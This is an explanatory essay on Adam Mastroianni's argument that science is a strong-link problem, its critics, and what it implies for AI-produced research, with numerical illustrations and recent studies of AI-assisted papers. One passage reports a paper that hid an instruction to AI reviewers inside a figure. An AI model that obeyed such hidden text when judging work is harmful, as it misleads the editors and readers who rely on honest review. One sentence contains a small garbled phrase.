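# Adam Mastroianni's "Science Is a Strong-Link Problem" and AI-accelerated science

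## What the essay argues, and the main objections

In *Science is a strong-link problem*, published on 11 April 2023 in his newsletter, Experimental History, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni argues that scientific progress depends almost entirely on the best research and hardly at all on the worst. If that is right, institutions that try to stop bad research may do little good, and some harm, because they also stop some of the best work. The main one is peer review, in which outside experts vet a paper before a journal publishes it or a proposal before an agency funds it. The argument bears on AI because AI systems can write very large numbers of papers. On Mastroianni's view, many more ordinary papers would matter little either way, and the important question is whether AI can produce the rare results that matter most.

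Mastroianni finished a doctorate at Harvard in 2021 and, according to Matter's profile *Adam Mastroianni*, did postdoctoral research at Columbia Business School. He reached a wide audience in December 2022 with *The rise and fall of peer review*, which called sixty years of universal peer review a failed experiment. Near its end, *The rise and fall of peer review* uses the strong-link idea to explain why peer review had seemed reasonable. The 2023 essay turns that idea into a general argument.

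### Weak links and strong links

In a weak-link problem, the overall result depends on how good the worst contributions are. Mastroianni's main example is food safety. One contaminated product can kill a customer, however good the other products are, so it makes sense for the US Food and Drug Administration to inspect plants, set minimum standards and ban dangerous foods. Car engines are another example, since good spark plugs don't help if the transmission is broken.

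In a strong-link problem, the overall result depends on how good the best contributions are. Music is an example, because people listen to what they like and never hear most of the rest, so a bad album does them almost no harm. Requiring musicians to pass an exam before releasing a song would block a lot of bad music that the public ignores anyway, but it would also block some great music.

Choosing a doctor can be a weak-link or a strong-link problem, depending on what the patient needs. A patient who needs a wart removed will do fine with an average doctor and mainly wants to avoid a quack, so licences and drug checks serve that patient well. A patient with a terminal disease gains nothing from an average doctor and may resent every rule that blocks a risky treatment. Much of the later dispute about science is likewise about who is using the research and for what.

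Mastroianni says in a footnote that he first heard the terms on a podcast about a book. The podcast is almost certainly Revisionist History's *My Little Hundred Million* (2016), in which the journalist Malcolm Gladwell compares soccer, where a team gains most by upgrading its weakest player, with basketball, where the superstar matters most. The book is probably Anderson and Sally's *The Numbers Game*, a soccer study that Gladwell endorsed. Gladwell used the distinction for nearly the opposite purpose. He attacked donors who give hundreds of millions of dollars to universities that are already rich, and he wanted more attention to the weak links, as Marotta On Money's *Is It Better to Give to a Strong Link or a Weak Link?* recounts.

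Economists had a formal version decades earlier. They had usually assumed that the amount of a public good (one that a whole community shares) is the sum of what each member contributes. Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules also matter in practice. Under the weakest-link rule the community gets only the smallest individual contribution, and under the best-shot rule it gets the largest. To see how much depends on the rule, suppose a field produces five papers, with qualities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10.

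| Rule for the overall result | All five papers | Without the worst | Without the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (weak-link) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Maximum (strong-link) | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 4.75 | 2.5 |

Under the maximum rule, a journal does nothing for the field's progress by rejecting the four lesser papers, but it loses most of that progress if it rejects the best one.

Mastroianni draws two opposite lists of advice from this. The blog post Rad Geek People's Daily's *Posts from February 2025* (2025) reproduces both. For weak-link problems, he advises reducing variance, keeping gates, improving the worst and avoiding risk. For strong-link problems, he advises increasing variance and "weirdness", removing the gates, improving the best, ignoring the worst, and accepting risk "because the downside doesn't matter".

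### The argument about science

Mastroianni begins with ideas that science has abandoned, such as phlogiston, the luminiferous ether, geocentrism and the belief that each sperm cell contains a tiny curled-up person. He reasons that if good and bad ideas lasted equally well, current belief would be a random mixture of the smartest and dumbest ideas anyone ever had. It plainly isn't, so better ideas must tend to last. In the 2022 essay he says they last because they are more useful. Newton's laws survived because people can do things with them, while his recipe for the Philosopher's Stone did not. Journals rarely used outside reviewers before the 1960s, so most of this sorting of good ideas from bad took place without them. This supports his argument, but it leaves open how much of the sorting depended on other checks, such as scientists repeating one another's experiments.

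The second step concerns what filtering removes. A reviewer who stops bad papers will also stop some good ones, and Mastroianni holds that the good ones are disproportionately the unusual ones, because reviewers are less likely to approve work that is novel, risky or interdisciplinary. For a weak-link problem this would be a tolerable price. For a strong-link problem it is a disaster, since the rejected paper might be the 10 in the table. (A follow-up by another writer, *a model of strong link science and peer review*, treats the trade-off formally.)

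Mastroianni therefore says that journals and grant panels are trying to solve the wrong problem. He says the same of the large replication projects, in which teams repeat a batch of published studies and report how many give the same result. He thinks most studies, like most novels, don't matter, so announcing that only 36% of studies replicate is like pulling novels off a bookshop shelf and announcing that only 36% are any good.

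He offers two reasons why scientists behave this way anyway. The first is fear that a single hostile member of a hiring committee or grant panel could end their career, which leads them to choose safe projects. The second is status. He suspects that many scientists who want to keep bad research out of journals really want to keep undeserving people from getting ahead.

Mastroianni concedes that worse ideas "can soak up resources and waste our time", that frauds can mislead people for a while, and that the better theory may take longer than a human lifetime to win. He also denies that being a strong-link problem means science is now in good shape. These concessions are in tension with his statement that in the long run the bad work "doesn't matter at all". If a false theory absorbs a field's money for forty years, it prevents some of the best work that would have been done in that time.

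### How far the evidence supports it

Mastroianni makes a causal claim as well as a conceptual one. He presents the record of recent decades as the "reward for a generation of weak-link thinking". His evidence for this varies a good deal in strength.

Mastroianni cites an estimate that scientists collectively spend about 15,000 years reviewing papers every year. He also says that journals publish about 4.7 million articles annually, which works out to about 28 hours of reviewing per published article if these are calendar years, or about six if they are working years of 2,000 hours. The estimate shows that peer review takes a lot of scientists' time, but not whether review is harmful, useless or worth that time.

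Better evidence comes from experiments that he describes in the 2022 essay, in which researchers planted errors in papers and counted how many the reviewers found. In three such studies, reviewers caught 30%, 25% and 29% of the major flaws. These results directly support the view that journals filter badly, but only by showing that they let bad papers in. The strong-link argument depends on journals keeping good papers out. The same essay says that scientists whose papers a journal rejects usually just send them to another one. If so, journals mostly delay good papers, which does much less harm than losing them. Mastroianni's stronger point here may be about work that nobody starts. He thinks people stop having unpopular ideas when they know reviewers must approve them, which is plausible but very hard to measure.

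Grant panels differ from journals because an experiment that nobody funds usually doesn't take place. The argument therefore seems strongest for funding and weaker for publishing, although Mastroianni treats the two together.

The long-run trends are the most striking part of the case. Mastroianni reports that the US government spends about ten times as much on science as it did in 1956, after inflation, and that there are far more scientists and papers. Yet by the measures he cites, research productivity has fallen for decades, new work is less "disruptive" (it displaces older work less), and scientists rate older discoveries above recent ones. These trends don't isolate the effect of peer review or any other filter. In 2022, Mastroianni described the spread of peer review as an experiment with no randomisation and no control group, called the trends "all confounded", and concluded only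 that review might have hurt. He omits that caution from the 2023 essay. He also dismisses the main rival explanation, that the easier discoveries came first, with a link to another essay and a joke about fighting anyone who believes it.

The disruptiveness figure has a further problem if it is an average over all papers. Adding a million ordinary papers lowers the average without removing any great ones, and by Mastroianni's own reasoning only the great ones matter. He needs a count of major discoveries over time. If that count stayed flat while spending rose tenfold, it would still be bad news, but it would be a different finding from a decline in average disruptiveness.

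Several Nobel laureates have also said that prize-winning scientists would struggle under today's system. Peter Higgs said, "Today I wouldn't get an academic job", because he would not look productive enough. Sydney Brenner said that a modern committee would have marked down Frederick Sanger, who won two Nobel Prizes, for publishing little of importance between 1952 and 1967. Carol Greider doubted that she could now get funding for her early prize-winning work, which was well outside the mainstream. These people know how their discoveries came about, and their testimony makes it plausible that committees that count output would reject slow or odd projects. But they all succeeded, and nobody has asked the scientists who had equal freedom in the 1960s and discovered nothing. Some of the laureates' remarks also suggest that the problem is a shortage of money and jobs more than the way committees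 choose. John Sulston started his career when universities were expanding and jobs were easy to get. Jeffrey Hall, who ran out of research money, complained that there are now so many applicants that even a good proposal can fail. Even a funder that favored risky projects would have to reject most of those applicants.

The claim that carries the most causal weight is the one about reviewers disfavouring novel, risky and interdisciplinary work. It gets one sentence.

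### Where bad research does matter

Mastroianni reposted the essay in early 2025, and readers argued over it again, with one bringing up OpenAI's new Deep Research tool. The first reader to object in the Experimental History thread cited Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent paper linking vaccination to autism. Because this single bad paper had terrible effects, the reader concluded that publication is a weak-link problem, even if funding is mostly a strong-link one. Another reader connected the paper's influence to the measles outbreak then under way in Texas.

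Mastroianni himself used the case in the 2022 essay as evidence against peer review. Reviewers at one of the world's most prestigious journals let the paper through, and the journal took twelve years to retract it. He compared such review to a food inspector who only sniffs the beef before putting on an approval sticker, which leads people to trust meat that nobody has properly checked. This is an effective criticism of peer review. But he also asked how many children had missed their shots because of "one rotten paper". That question makes sense only if a bad paper can do great damage, so the example also counts against the claim that the worst work hardly matters.

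He had also responded to the fear that scrapping review would release a mass of anti-vaccine and creationist papers. In *The dance of the naked emperors*, a follow-up to the peer-review essay, he answered that creationists already have a peer-reviewed journal and still fail to persuade most people, because their arguments are worse. He argued that scientists would ignore bad papers as they ignore junk mail. He also argued that people would not churn out papers for credit, because uploading a file would earn none, just as a Nobel Prize that anyone could print at home would be worthless. This is a reasonable account of what specialists do, but most parents deciding about a vaccine are not specialists, and their child could catch measles before the truth wins out.

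The objection from medicine is less dramatic but perhaps more serious, because it doesn't depend on fraud. A reader of the original essay, also on Experimental History, has a doctor friend who complains that the research behind some very common drugs is weak. Despite hundreds of papers and dozens of meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results), large uncertainties remain that one well-designed study could settle. On the repost, another reader pointed to medical reversal, in which better trials show that an established treatment doesn't work, and argued that the best work dominates only if people ignore the weak work, which they often don't. Others made the same point about policies that institutions had based on psychological "priming" studies, which later failed to replicate.

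The first of these readers called this pattern an "average-level" problem. The reader accepted that science is a strong-link problem when it seeks great leaps, but said that society also uses science to answer many small empirical questions, for which the typical quality of research matters most. An average-level problem corresponds to the last row of the table above, and roughly to the simple sum that economists assumed before Hirshleifer. This reader looks up a figure in the literature every week at work, and so relies on ordinary papers and benefits when they improve. The reader would gladly trade the "shiny" theoretical advances that get papers into top journals for more and better data.

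Taxonomy, the classification of living things, is an even harder case for Mastroianni's argument. A reader on the repost pointed out that it rests on work going back to Linnaeus, in the eighteenth century. A biologist who invents a species, or describes one carelessly, leaves an error in the record that others use to identify animals and reconstruct their ancestry, and a brilliant paper elsewhere doesn't correct it. The same reader noticed that Mastroianni himself had called for large, high-quality studies of things like flossing and sunscreen. Such a study is worth having only if people can trust its result, which requires the researchers to get every part of it right, as in a weak-link problem.

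Someone who reads a bad novel knows by the end that it is bad, but a false finding can look exactly like a true one until somebody repeats the experiment. So even a person who cares only about the best research needs a way to tell which research that is. Mastroianni is right that repeating a convenient sample of forgettable studies does little to help. But replication is not inherently weak-link thinking, because repeating the results that others most want to build on would serve a strong-link science well.

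Two further objections concern his remedies. One reader of the repost observed that the essay uses "outlier" to mean two different things, better and weirder. More weirdness helps only if some of the weird work turns out to be excellent. Another reader, in 2023, agreed that science is a strong-link problem but thought this supported one kind of review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. The reader argued that such review lets through more good papers but also more bad ones, and that anyone who accepts the strong-link view should welcome that trade-off.

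### Mastroianni's reply

Mastroianni answered that the Wakefield objection conflates two problems. Understanding the world is a strong-link problem, while making sure that everyone believes the right things is a weak-link one. He suggested calling the first "science" and the second, maybe, "science communication". The next commenter disagreed and reminded him that he had made his name with "an essay calling for the end of journals and peer review". Journals are how scientists communicate, so if communication is a weak-link problem, removing the checks on it is the wrong remedy by Mastroianni's own rules.

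The rejoinder seems right to me​ant as a point about journals, and it shifts the ground of the dispute.

Mastroianni can still oppose peer review because it catches too few errors to be worthwhile. But that case depends on the experiments with planted flaws, and it would be just as strong if science were entirely a weak-link problem, because a filter that misses about 70% of major flaws is a poor way to keep out bad work.

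The distinction also doesn't answer the objections from taxonomy and drug trials. An invented species misleads the biologists who build on it, and a badly designed trial leaves doctors not knowing whether a drug works. Both are failures to understand the world, which better communication would not fix.

The reply does successfully defend the claim about exploration, meaning the choice of which ideas to pursue and fund. Several critics had already accepted that claim. The reader who raised Wakefield thought funding was mostly a strong-link problem, and another wanted much more freedom in doing research and much more rigour in publishing it. A funder looking for a new theory can accept many failures for one success, but a doctor choosing a prescription from the published evidence can't.

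## How Mastroianni and his readers apply the argument to AI

The 2023 essay doesn't discuss AI. Mastroianni turned to the subject in 2025 with *Bag of words, have mercy on us*, a post about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. It came out by about August and was his fourth most-viewed post of the year, according to Audible's listing of the audio edition of his newsletter, Experimental History. By early April 2026 he had published a second post, *Infinite midwit*, which explicitly applies the strong-link argument to AI.

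Mastroianni's view across the two posts is that AI will speed up research where scientists already know what they are looking for, but won't supply the new ideas that a strong-link science depends on. Some of his readers' objections concern only his description of LLMs, while others would undermine his conclusion if correct.

### The bag of words

Mastroianni thinks people misunderstand LLMs because they treat them as minds. He argues that if someone covered a backhoe with skin, painted eyes on it and made it grunt whenever it lifted something, onlookers would start to wonder whether it had a ghost inside. Their reaction would reveal a lot about them but nothing about backhoes. He suggests picturing an LLM instead as a bag of words that returns whatever best fits the user's prompt.

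By Mastroianni's account, an LLM should do well when the bag already contains the pattern the user needs. He says a bag filled with data from 170,000 proteins will predict fairly well how proteins fold, and one filled with chemical reactions can show a chemist how to make new molecules. The answers are new in both cases, but they follow the same regularities as the old data. In *A beautiful explanation of what LLMs cannot do*, corbin, a forum user who admired the post, objected that the image leaves out structure, since the way a protein folds depends on the order of its amino acids as well as on which ones it has. Including structure improves the metaphor but doesn't change its prediction about when LLMs will do well.

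Mastroianni is more pessimistic about the larger steps in science. He imagines a bag of words filled in the early 1600s. The words it needed would not exist yet, so reordering the ones it had would not be enough. Corbin thought this was a minor obstacle in practice, since people who lack a word put one together and carry on. But that answer relies on people to do what Mastroianni doubts a model can do. Corbin worried instead that LLMs cannot define one word in terms of others. That is hard to reconcile with the long formal proofs that models now write, which depend on definitions.

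Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg describe a similar thought experiment in a paper discussed in the Vatican Observatory's *Galileo condemned by AI*. Their imaginary LLM is trained on everything published up to 1633, the year of Galileo's trial. They argue that it would call his sun-centred system delusional, because two thousand years of earth-centred texts would far outnumber the few by Copernicus and his followers. It also couldn't tell Galileo's apparent delusion from Tycho Brahe's real one, astrology.

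Felin and Holweg's version describes the answer such a model would typically give, which hardly matters for a strong-link problem. Most learned people in 1633 would presumably have got the question wrong too, and astronomy advanced because a few got it right. So a fairer test would be to ask the model for thousands of different theories and see whether any was good. The sun-centred theory would probably be among them, since Copernicus's work would be in its training data, but picking it out would be hard.

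A reader on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, came close to this point after the user ntnbr posted *Bag of words, have mercy on us* there in December 2025. The reader compared an LLM to the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that shelves truth alongside gibberish. A visitor might stumble on some future truth but would still have to tell it from the gibberish. A model that has only text to go on can't look through a telescope as Galileo could, and this seems to be the sound part of Felin and Holweg's argument.

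Someone could run a version of the experiment. In *AI Like It's 1930*, Bilder (2025) proposed training a modern LLM only on text written before 1930, or before another cutoff that leaves enough data. Researchers would then see whether it could help them recreate a later breakthrough. Their questions could not use any later terms or ideas, because asking about the double helix, for example, would give away much of the answer. A success would refute the strong reading of Mastroianni's example, but a failure would be harder to interpret because the model would have learned from far less text than today's models.

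If the metaphor is right about what LLMs produce, they might also be bad at strong-link problems in particular. Such problems reward "taking more weirder shots", in the words of *The Death of Deviance*, an Infinite Loops podcast episode with Mastroianni as the guest. A system that returns whatever best fits the prompt would take many shots, but most of them would be ordinary, which is a reason to doubt that volume alone will help.

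### What "Infinite midwit" adds

In internet slang, a midwit is someone of middling intelligence who passes for clever. Mastroianni's "infinite midwit" is a helper who is always available and knows a lot but is smart only in some ways.

He explains those ways with a distinction he had used before. A commenter on the 2025 Experimental History repost remembered it from his essay on why smart people aren't happier, where he divides problems into well-defined and poorly defined ones. A well-defined problem has a clear statement and an agreed test of success, and a poorly defined problem lacks one or both. His examples in *Infinite midwit* are finding the cube root of 38,126 (well-defined) and working out how to live a good life (poorly defined). He now calls the ability to solve well-defined problems "objective intelligence" and the ability to solve poorly defined ones "subjective intelligence",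 and he holds that AI has only objective intelligence.

He also denies that any quantity of objective intelligence can turn into the other kind. He says people who believe it can are treating the world like the board game Settlers of Catan, where a player with enough of one resource can trade it for any other. In college, he knew a brilliant student who arrived late to exams and forgot to hand in finished essays. If intelligence could be traded this way, the student could have exchanged some of it for punctuality.

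Mastroianni's first example of what is missing is good writing. He occasionally asks the leading models to write one of his posts. He can't fault the grammar, but the metaphors don't quite hold together and every sentence is presented as a revelation. He finds it hard to describe what would improve the posts, and he thinks this is the problem, because developers can't reduce a fault they can't measure. He cites three other writers who agree with him. A reader in Experimental History compared this to a survey of four people whose income and self-respect depend on being uniquely good at writing. Another pointed out that a model's bland default output doesn't show what it can write with better prompting, which somebody would have to test. Both replies are fair, but we learn little about science from either.

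Mastroianni's evidence about research comes from psychology. When his PhD adviser was a graduate student, he recruited study participants by phone, and 30 in a semester was a good result. Software for managing volunteers later doubled the speed. Then Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, made recruitment about a thousand times faster. Google Scholar turned half a day in the library into a two-second search, and statistics programs sped up the analysis. Mastroianni questions whether psychology has made much progress at all, so he isn't optimistic that another labour-saving tool will help. People already say that LLMs can write a passable social science paper, but in his view a lack of papers was never the problem. "Science is a strong link problem", he writes, and it needs new paradigms (basic frameworks for a field) rather than "taller towers of journal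 articles".

This case is useful because the cost of several steps fell so far and so fast. It is only one field, though, and the judgment that it has barely progressed is Mastroianni's own. He doesn't extend that judgment to every science. He expects AI to greatly speed up fields that have a paradigm and need only more assistants or a laboratory that runs all night, and he says it already has. But each of these fields will then reach its next bottleneck, the slowest necessary stage, which limits the whole process. He calls the failure to expect this "bottleneck blindness". For example, someone short of cash thinks every problem is a cash problem, but after getting some, they find that they lack time, then motivation, then ideas.

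In research, the bottleneck that most concerns Mastroianni is taste, or knowing which ideas deserve the work. He compares today's AI to two people found in most academic departments: Madame Stats, who can analyse anything, and Mr. Encyclopedia, who has read every paper. Together they can tell a researcher whether someone has already done the experiment and whether the numbers are right, but not whether the idea is boring. One commenter on the essay, a scientist and programmer, had also found at work that AI was incredibly powerful in some domains but had no taste.

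Mastroianni says he acquired his taste by boring his adviser for five years. The worst ideas bored the adviser at once and the half-decent ones after a few hours. This account doesn't fit well with his claim that nobody can train subjective intelligence, because five years of an expert's reactions is a kind of training, even if nobody wrote down a score. *Ingest*, a set of online reading notes on the essay, likewise concludes that people may learn taste through repeated exposure to an expert's boredom. It also offers a simpler account of the distinction, in which AI improves quickly at tasks where answers are easy to check and slowly at tasks where they aren't. This explains his examples about as well, and it implies that the boundary could move. Mastroianni partly allows for this at the end of the essay, where he says that if a future model writes better posts than he does, it will be because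 someone found a way of "hardening the squishy problems".

A second difficulty is that Mastroianni's warning about bad taste fits an individual researcher, who has only one career, better than it fits science as a whole. He warns that when literature reviews and statistical tests take no effort, bad taste becomes "a death sentence", because a researcher can spend forever applying sound methods to stupid projects. For science as a whole, however, the 2023 essay recommends making more attempts and ignoring the failures. If AI makes attempts nearly effortless, stupid projects should be more tolerable than they used to be, unless they use up something still scarce, such as the time of the people who have to read the results.

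### Which objections reach the strong-link argument

Many readers of *Bag of words* argued about whether LLMs resemble people. One commenter on Experimental History said that the metaphor describes humans just as well, so it can't distinguish them from LLMs. This dispute doesn't affect the strong-link argument, because a machine doesn't have to resemble a person to produce the best paper in a field.

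Another reader wished Mastroianni would write "LLMs" when he means LLMs, because "AI" also covers algorithms that nobody has invented yet. This reader argued that human brains don't run on magic, so some future program could do whatever they do, perhaps soon and perhaps not for decades. The point limits his forecast, which *Infinite midwit* still makes about "AI", but it doesn't affect what he says about the systems scientists use now. A third reader complained that on this definition "AI" means whatever the speaker wants. It's true that no present evidence could count against a system that doesn't exist.

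The point about competition problems is more damaging. A commenter in ntnbr's thread recalled that earlier LLMs could answer a puzzle they had seen before but failed if it was slightly rephrased. Newer ones can solve a puzzle after seeing only a similar strategy. They have solved new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and the International Collegiate Programming Contest, which were in the training data only in a very abstract sense. Another commenter asked Claude, Anthropic's LLM, to write working code for processors with made-up instruction sets, the basic commands that a processor executes. This bears directly on the bag from the 1600s, because the model worked with a vocabulary that didn't exist when its developers trained it. But a person had supplied that vocabulary, just as the contest organisers had chosen problems they knew had solutions. Both examples count against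 the idea that LLMs only return what is in the bag, but neither shows a model choosing a good question.

The objection from reinforcement learning goes further. In this kind of training, a program tries things and receives a reward when it succeeds. A reader of *Bag of words* argued that it can therefore discover plenty that maximises the reward, possibly including things people wouldn't understand. If so, what people have already written doesn't limit what a model can find. Someone replied that reinforcement learning often just produces "a slightly more polite bag of words". That may be fair when a model is rewarded for pleasing users, but it poorly describes training on problems with checkable answers.

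A stronger reply in the same thread asked who adjusts the reward and how they define "better". The rules of Go settle who won, and a mathematical proof is either valid or not, but nobody has a comparable test for a promising new paradigm. Reinforcement learning therefore shows that an LLM can go beyond its text, but the line between well-defined and poorly defined problems stays roughly where *Infinite midwit* draws it. The famous open problems that AI later proved, in autumn 2026, were well-defined.

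One reader applied the strong-link idea to AI before Mastroianni did so in his own posts. In early 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports with citations. A commenter on the Experimental History repost said that the company was implicitly treating science as a weak-link problem. The tool automates summaries and citation hunting, and because it works with what scientists have already published, the commenter thought it could improve only papers with little new in them. Science advances by observing new things about the world, which the commenter said a language model "simply can't do".

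The criticism is right about a flood of competent papers, which would raise the typical quality of the literature without improving the best work. But saving time on routine work differs from setting a minimum standard because it also helps the best scientists. They hunt for citations too, and a tool that saves them a week may bring the best result a week sooner. The claim about observation is also too strong for systems that do more than produce text. Another commenter in the Hacker News thread noted that AI agents can already search for information they lack, write and run programs, and use other tools. An agent that can run a simulation or operate a laboratory instrument can get results that aren't in any existing paper.

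The sharpest objection to Mastroianni's *Infinite midwit* in Experimental History was that people who want to invest billions in AI for science aren't thinking of psychology, so his experience there is irrelevant. The objection bears on his conclusion, because he infers from psychology that faster work won't produce new paradigms. It doesn't refute him, since he had already granted that fields with a paradigm would gain. But it makes the size of AI's effect depend on how many sciences are like psychology, which he doesn't estimate. One reader thought biology might be. Mastroianni had described collaborators who have no bright ideas but collect some data anyway, then spend months wondering what it means. The reader said this sounded like much of biology today, where people hope AI will make sense of the data.

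## Whether mass-produced AI research helps

The strong-link argument alone doesn't settle whether many more AI-written papers would help science. If only the best paper counts, a million more papers might include a better one, but they might also make the best one harder to find. Which effect is larger depends on how widely AI papers vary in quality and how well scientists can tell the good ones from the rest.

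### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that paper quality follows a bell curve, with about two-thirds of papers within one standard deviation of the average. The best of 1,000 papers will then typically be 3.24 standard deviations above average, and the best of 1,000,000 about 4.86. A thousandfold increase in volume raises the best paper's distance above average by only half. If the million papers have the same average but half the spread, because AI systems produce competent but similar work, the best of them will typically be only 2.43 of the original standard deviations above it, which is worse than the best of the original thousand.

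Volume helps far more if exceptionally good papers are less rare than a bell curve implies. In a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, for example, doubling the quality threshold leaves a quarter as many papers above it. The quality of the best paper then grows with the square root of the number of papers, so a thousandfold increase in papers makes the best one about 32 times better.

Nobody can read a million papers, though, so scientists have to choose what to read partly by how good it looks. Selection accuracy is the correlation between how good a paper looks to them and how good it is. If quality and errors of judgment are both normally distributed, the expected quality of the best-looking paper is the selection accuracy times the expected quality of the best paper.

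| Papers | Spread | Selection accuracy | Best paper | Best-looking paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.86 | 2.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.3 | 4.86 | 1.46 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.43 | 1.22 |

If the extra papers cut selection accuracy from 0.5 to 0.3, readers end up with a slightly worse paper than they would have picked from the original thousand. With the full spread of quality, the larger volume helps only if accuracy stays above one-third.

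Adding many papers can also make good work harder to find, even if none of it is removed. Suppose a million papers with the same average quality but half the spread join the original thousand, and readers misjudge all of them by random amounts of the same typical size. The best paper available still has a quality of about 3.24. But there are so many new papers that readers will nearly always overrate one of them enough for it to look best. The expected quality of the best-looking paper is then only about 0.7, compared with 1.62 before.

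The illustration is too harsh in one respect, because its readers choose one paper and stop. Real scientists read many papers over many years and may later find a good one they missed at first.

### What filtering does in strong-link science

In April 2023 another writer followed up Mastroianni's essay with a graphical model of peer review. It plots a paper's impact against the quality of what goes into it, such as the lab work or theory. Most papers are of middling quality. In weak-link science the line is straight or bows outward, so turning a bad paper into an average one adds at least as much impact as turning an average one into an excellent one. In strong-link science the curve stays low until quality is very high and then rises steeply, so a small gain in quality at the top can add a great deal of impact.

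The writer then assumes, generously, that peer review removes exactly the worst half of all projects. Average quality rises by the same amount in both kinds of science. But the writer argues that average impact barely changes in strong-link science, because most of the surviving projects have little impact too. Since reviewing uses resources and reduces the number of projects, even this perfect filter might not be worth having. Real reviewers may do worse by also rejecting risky projects that would have had the most impact.

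This argument works better for journals than for funders. If a journal rejects the worst half of its submissions, the impact of the other half doesn't change. But a funder that could identify the worst half of projects could spend that money on twice as many projects like those in the better half. This would nearly double the total impact, since nearly all of it comes from the better half. The gain is smaller if only the single best paper counts. The filter then has the same effect as doubling the number of attempts, which in the bell-curve example raises the best of 1,000 papers from 3.24 to about 3.4.

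Readers' attention is limited, like a funder's money. As papers get easier to write, a filter that saves reading time becomes more valuable, provided that it takes few resources to run and rarely rejects the best work. Mastroianni expects scientists to ignore bad papers as they ignore junk mail, but bad papers may be harder to recognize.

### What AI has done to papers so far

There is some evidence that LLMs have made bad papers harder to recognise. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect LLM use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and measured how the wording differed from the originals. They assumed that an author adopted LLMs with their first flagged paper, then compared how that author's output changed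 with how it changed for similar authors who hadn't adopted LLMs.

Adopters posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science. The increase was 52.9% on bioRxiv, for biology, and 59.8% on SSRN, for the social sciences. The increase was largest, up to 89.3%, for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, which fits the idea that LLMs mostly saved people the work of writing in a second language.

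The team also examined whether complex prose still indicated good research. Among papers with no sign of LLM use, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, but among LLM-assisted papers, the more complex ones were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

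So one cue has stopped working, which might lower selection accuracy, but the study doesn't show that it has. The reviewers apparently weren't fooled, since they gave lower marks to the more elaborate LLM-assisted papers. The study also measures quality by success in peer review, a filter Mastroianni distrusts. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish causation, because the scientists who took up LLMs may have been about to write more anyway. Their data also end before much stronger models arrived.

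They worry that editors who can no longer judge papers by their prose will rely more on authors' reputations and institutions. That would be bad for a strong-link science because it would hurt unknown people with unusual ideas. The alternative is to have LLMs do some of the judging. In CEP's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), Mathijs de Vaan, one of the team, says the next step is to test whether LLMs can pick out the better and more rigorous papers. Some authors have already tried to manipulate such judges. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a retracted paper with an instruction to AI reviewers hidden in a figure, in tiny type the same colour as the graph.

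Retraction Watch also reports an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. The rise is steep, but the share is still below half a percent, and software can check whether a reference exists. These figures are also weak evidence about the best papers.

The other risk in the illustration was that AI work would vary too little. The largest relevant study is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026). They used a language model to find AI-assisted work among 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, leaving out mathematics and computer science. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers, received 4.84 times more citations and became project leaders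 1.37 years earlier than those who didn't.

To measure breadth, the team placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than batches of other papers, and follow-on engagement between scientists was 22% lower. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI tends to automate established fields, especially those rich in data, instead of opening new ones.

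This supports the worry about sameness, though less directly than it first appears. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so the comparison doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed by 4.63%. Most of them used older machine-learning methods, not LLMs. Research can also cover fewer topics and still vary widely in quality. AI papers were overrepresented in the most prestigious journals, so if citations and journal rank are reasonable guides to quality, AI may have improved some of the best work while concentrating it on fewer subjects.

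AI can also broaden research when it supplies missing data. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. They found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure increased by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one, but they found no such shift yet in early drug development.

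### The case that AI could slow science

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor accept most of Mastroianni's premises but are much more worried about the volume of papers. In *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), they argue that progress comes from breakthroughs such as plate tectonics, and that no number of papers within the older geology would have achieved the same. They cite Mastroianni against the view that science has slowed because the easy discoveries came first. Unlike Mastroianni, who thinks bad papers mostly don't matter, they think overproduction may be a cause of the slowdown.

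Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe what they call the production-progress paradox. Scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, yet by the available measures progress has been constant or slowing. They propose that limited attention explains this. When too many papers appear, readers fall back on the ones everybody already cites, and it is harder for a new idea to get noticed. They cite Chu and Evans, who found that a deluge of publications "entrenches top-cited papers". This gives scientists less reason to attempt anything unusual, especially when universities judge them by how much they publish. Narayanan and Kapoor compare using AI to produce papers faster to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

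The trends are consistent with this account but don't establish it. One of the studies they cite found that breakthroughs make up a shrinking share of papers while their number stays roughly constant. That is closer to the count of major discoveries that Mastroianni needed for his essay. It suggests that the extra papers added little, but it doesn't show that they did harm. Chu and Evans offer better evidence of harm, though a stable list of top-cited papers could also mean that a field has found its best ideas. A reader commenting on the essay cited a paper that attributes the apparent decline in disruptiveness to a plotting error. The two replied that they found the original team's defence broadly convincing, but that people should treat the finding as preliminary and weigh it with the other evidence of a slowdown.

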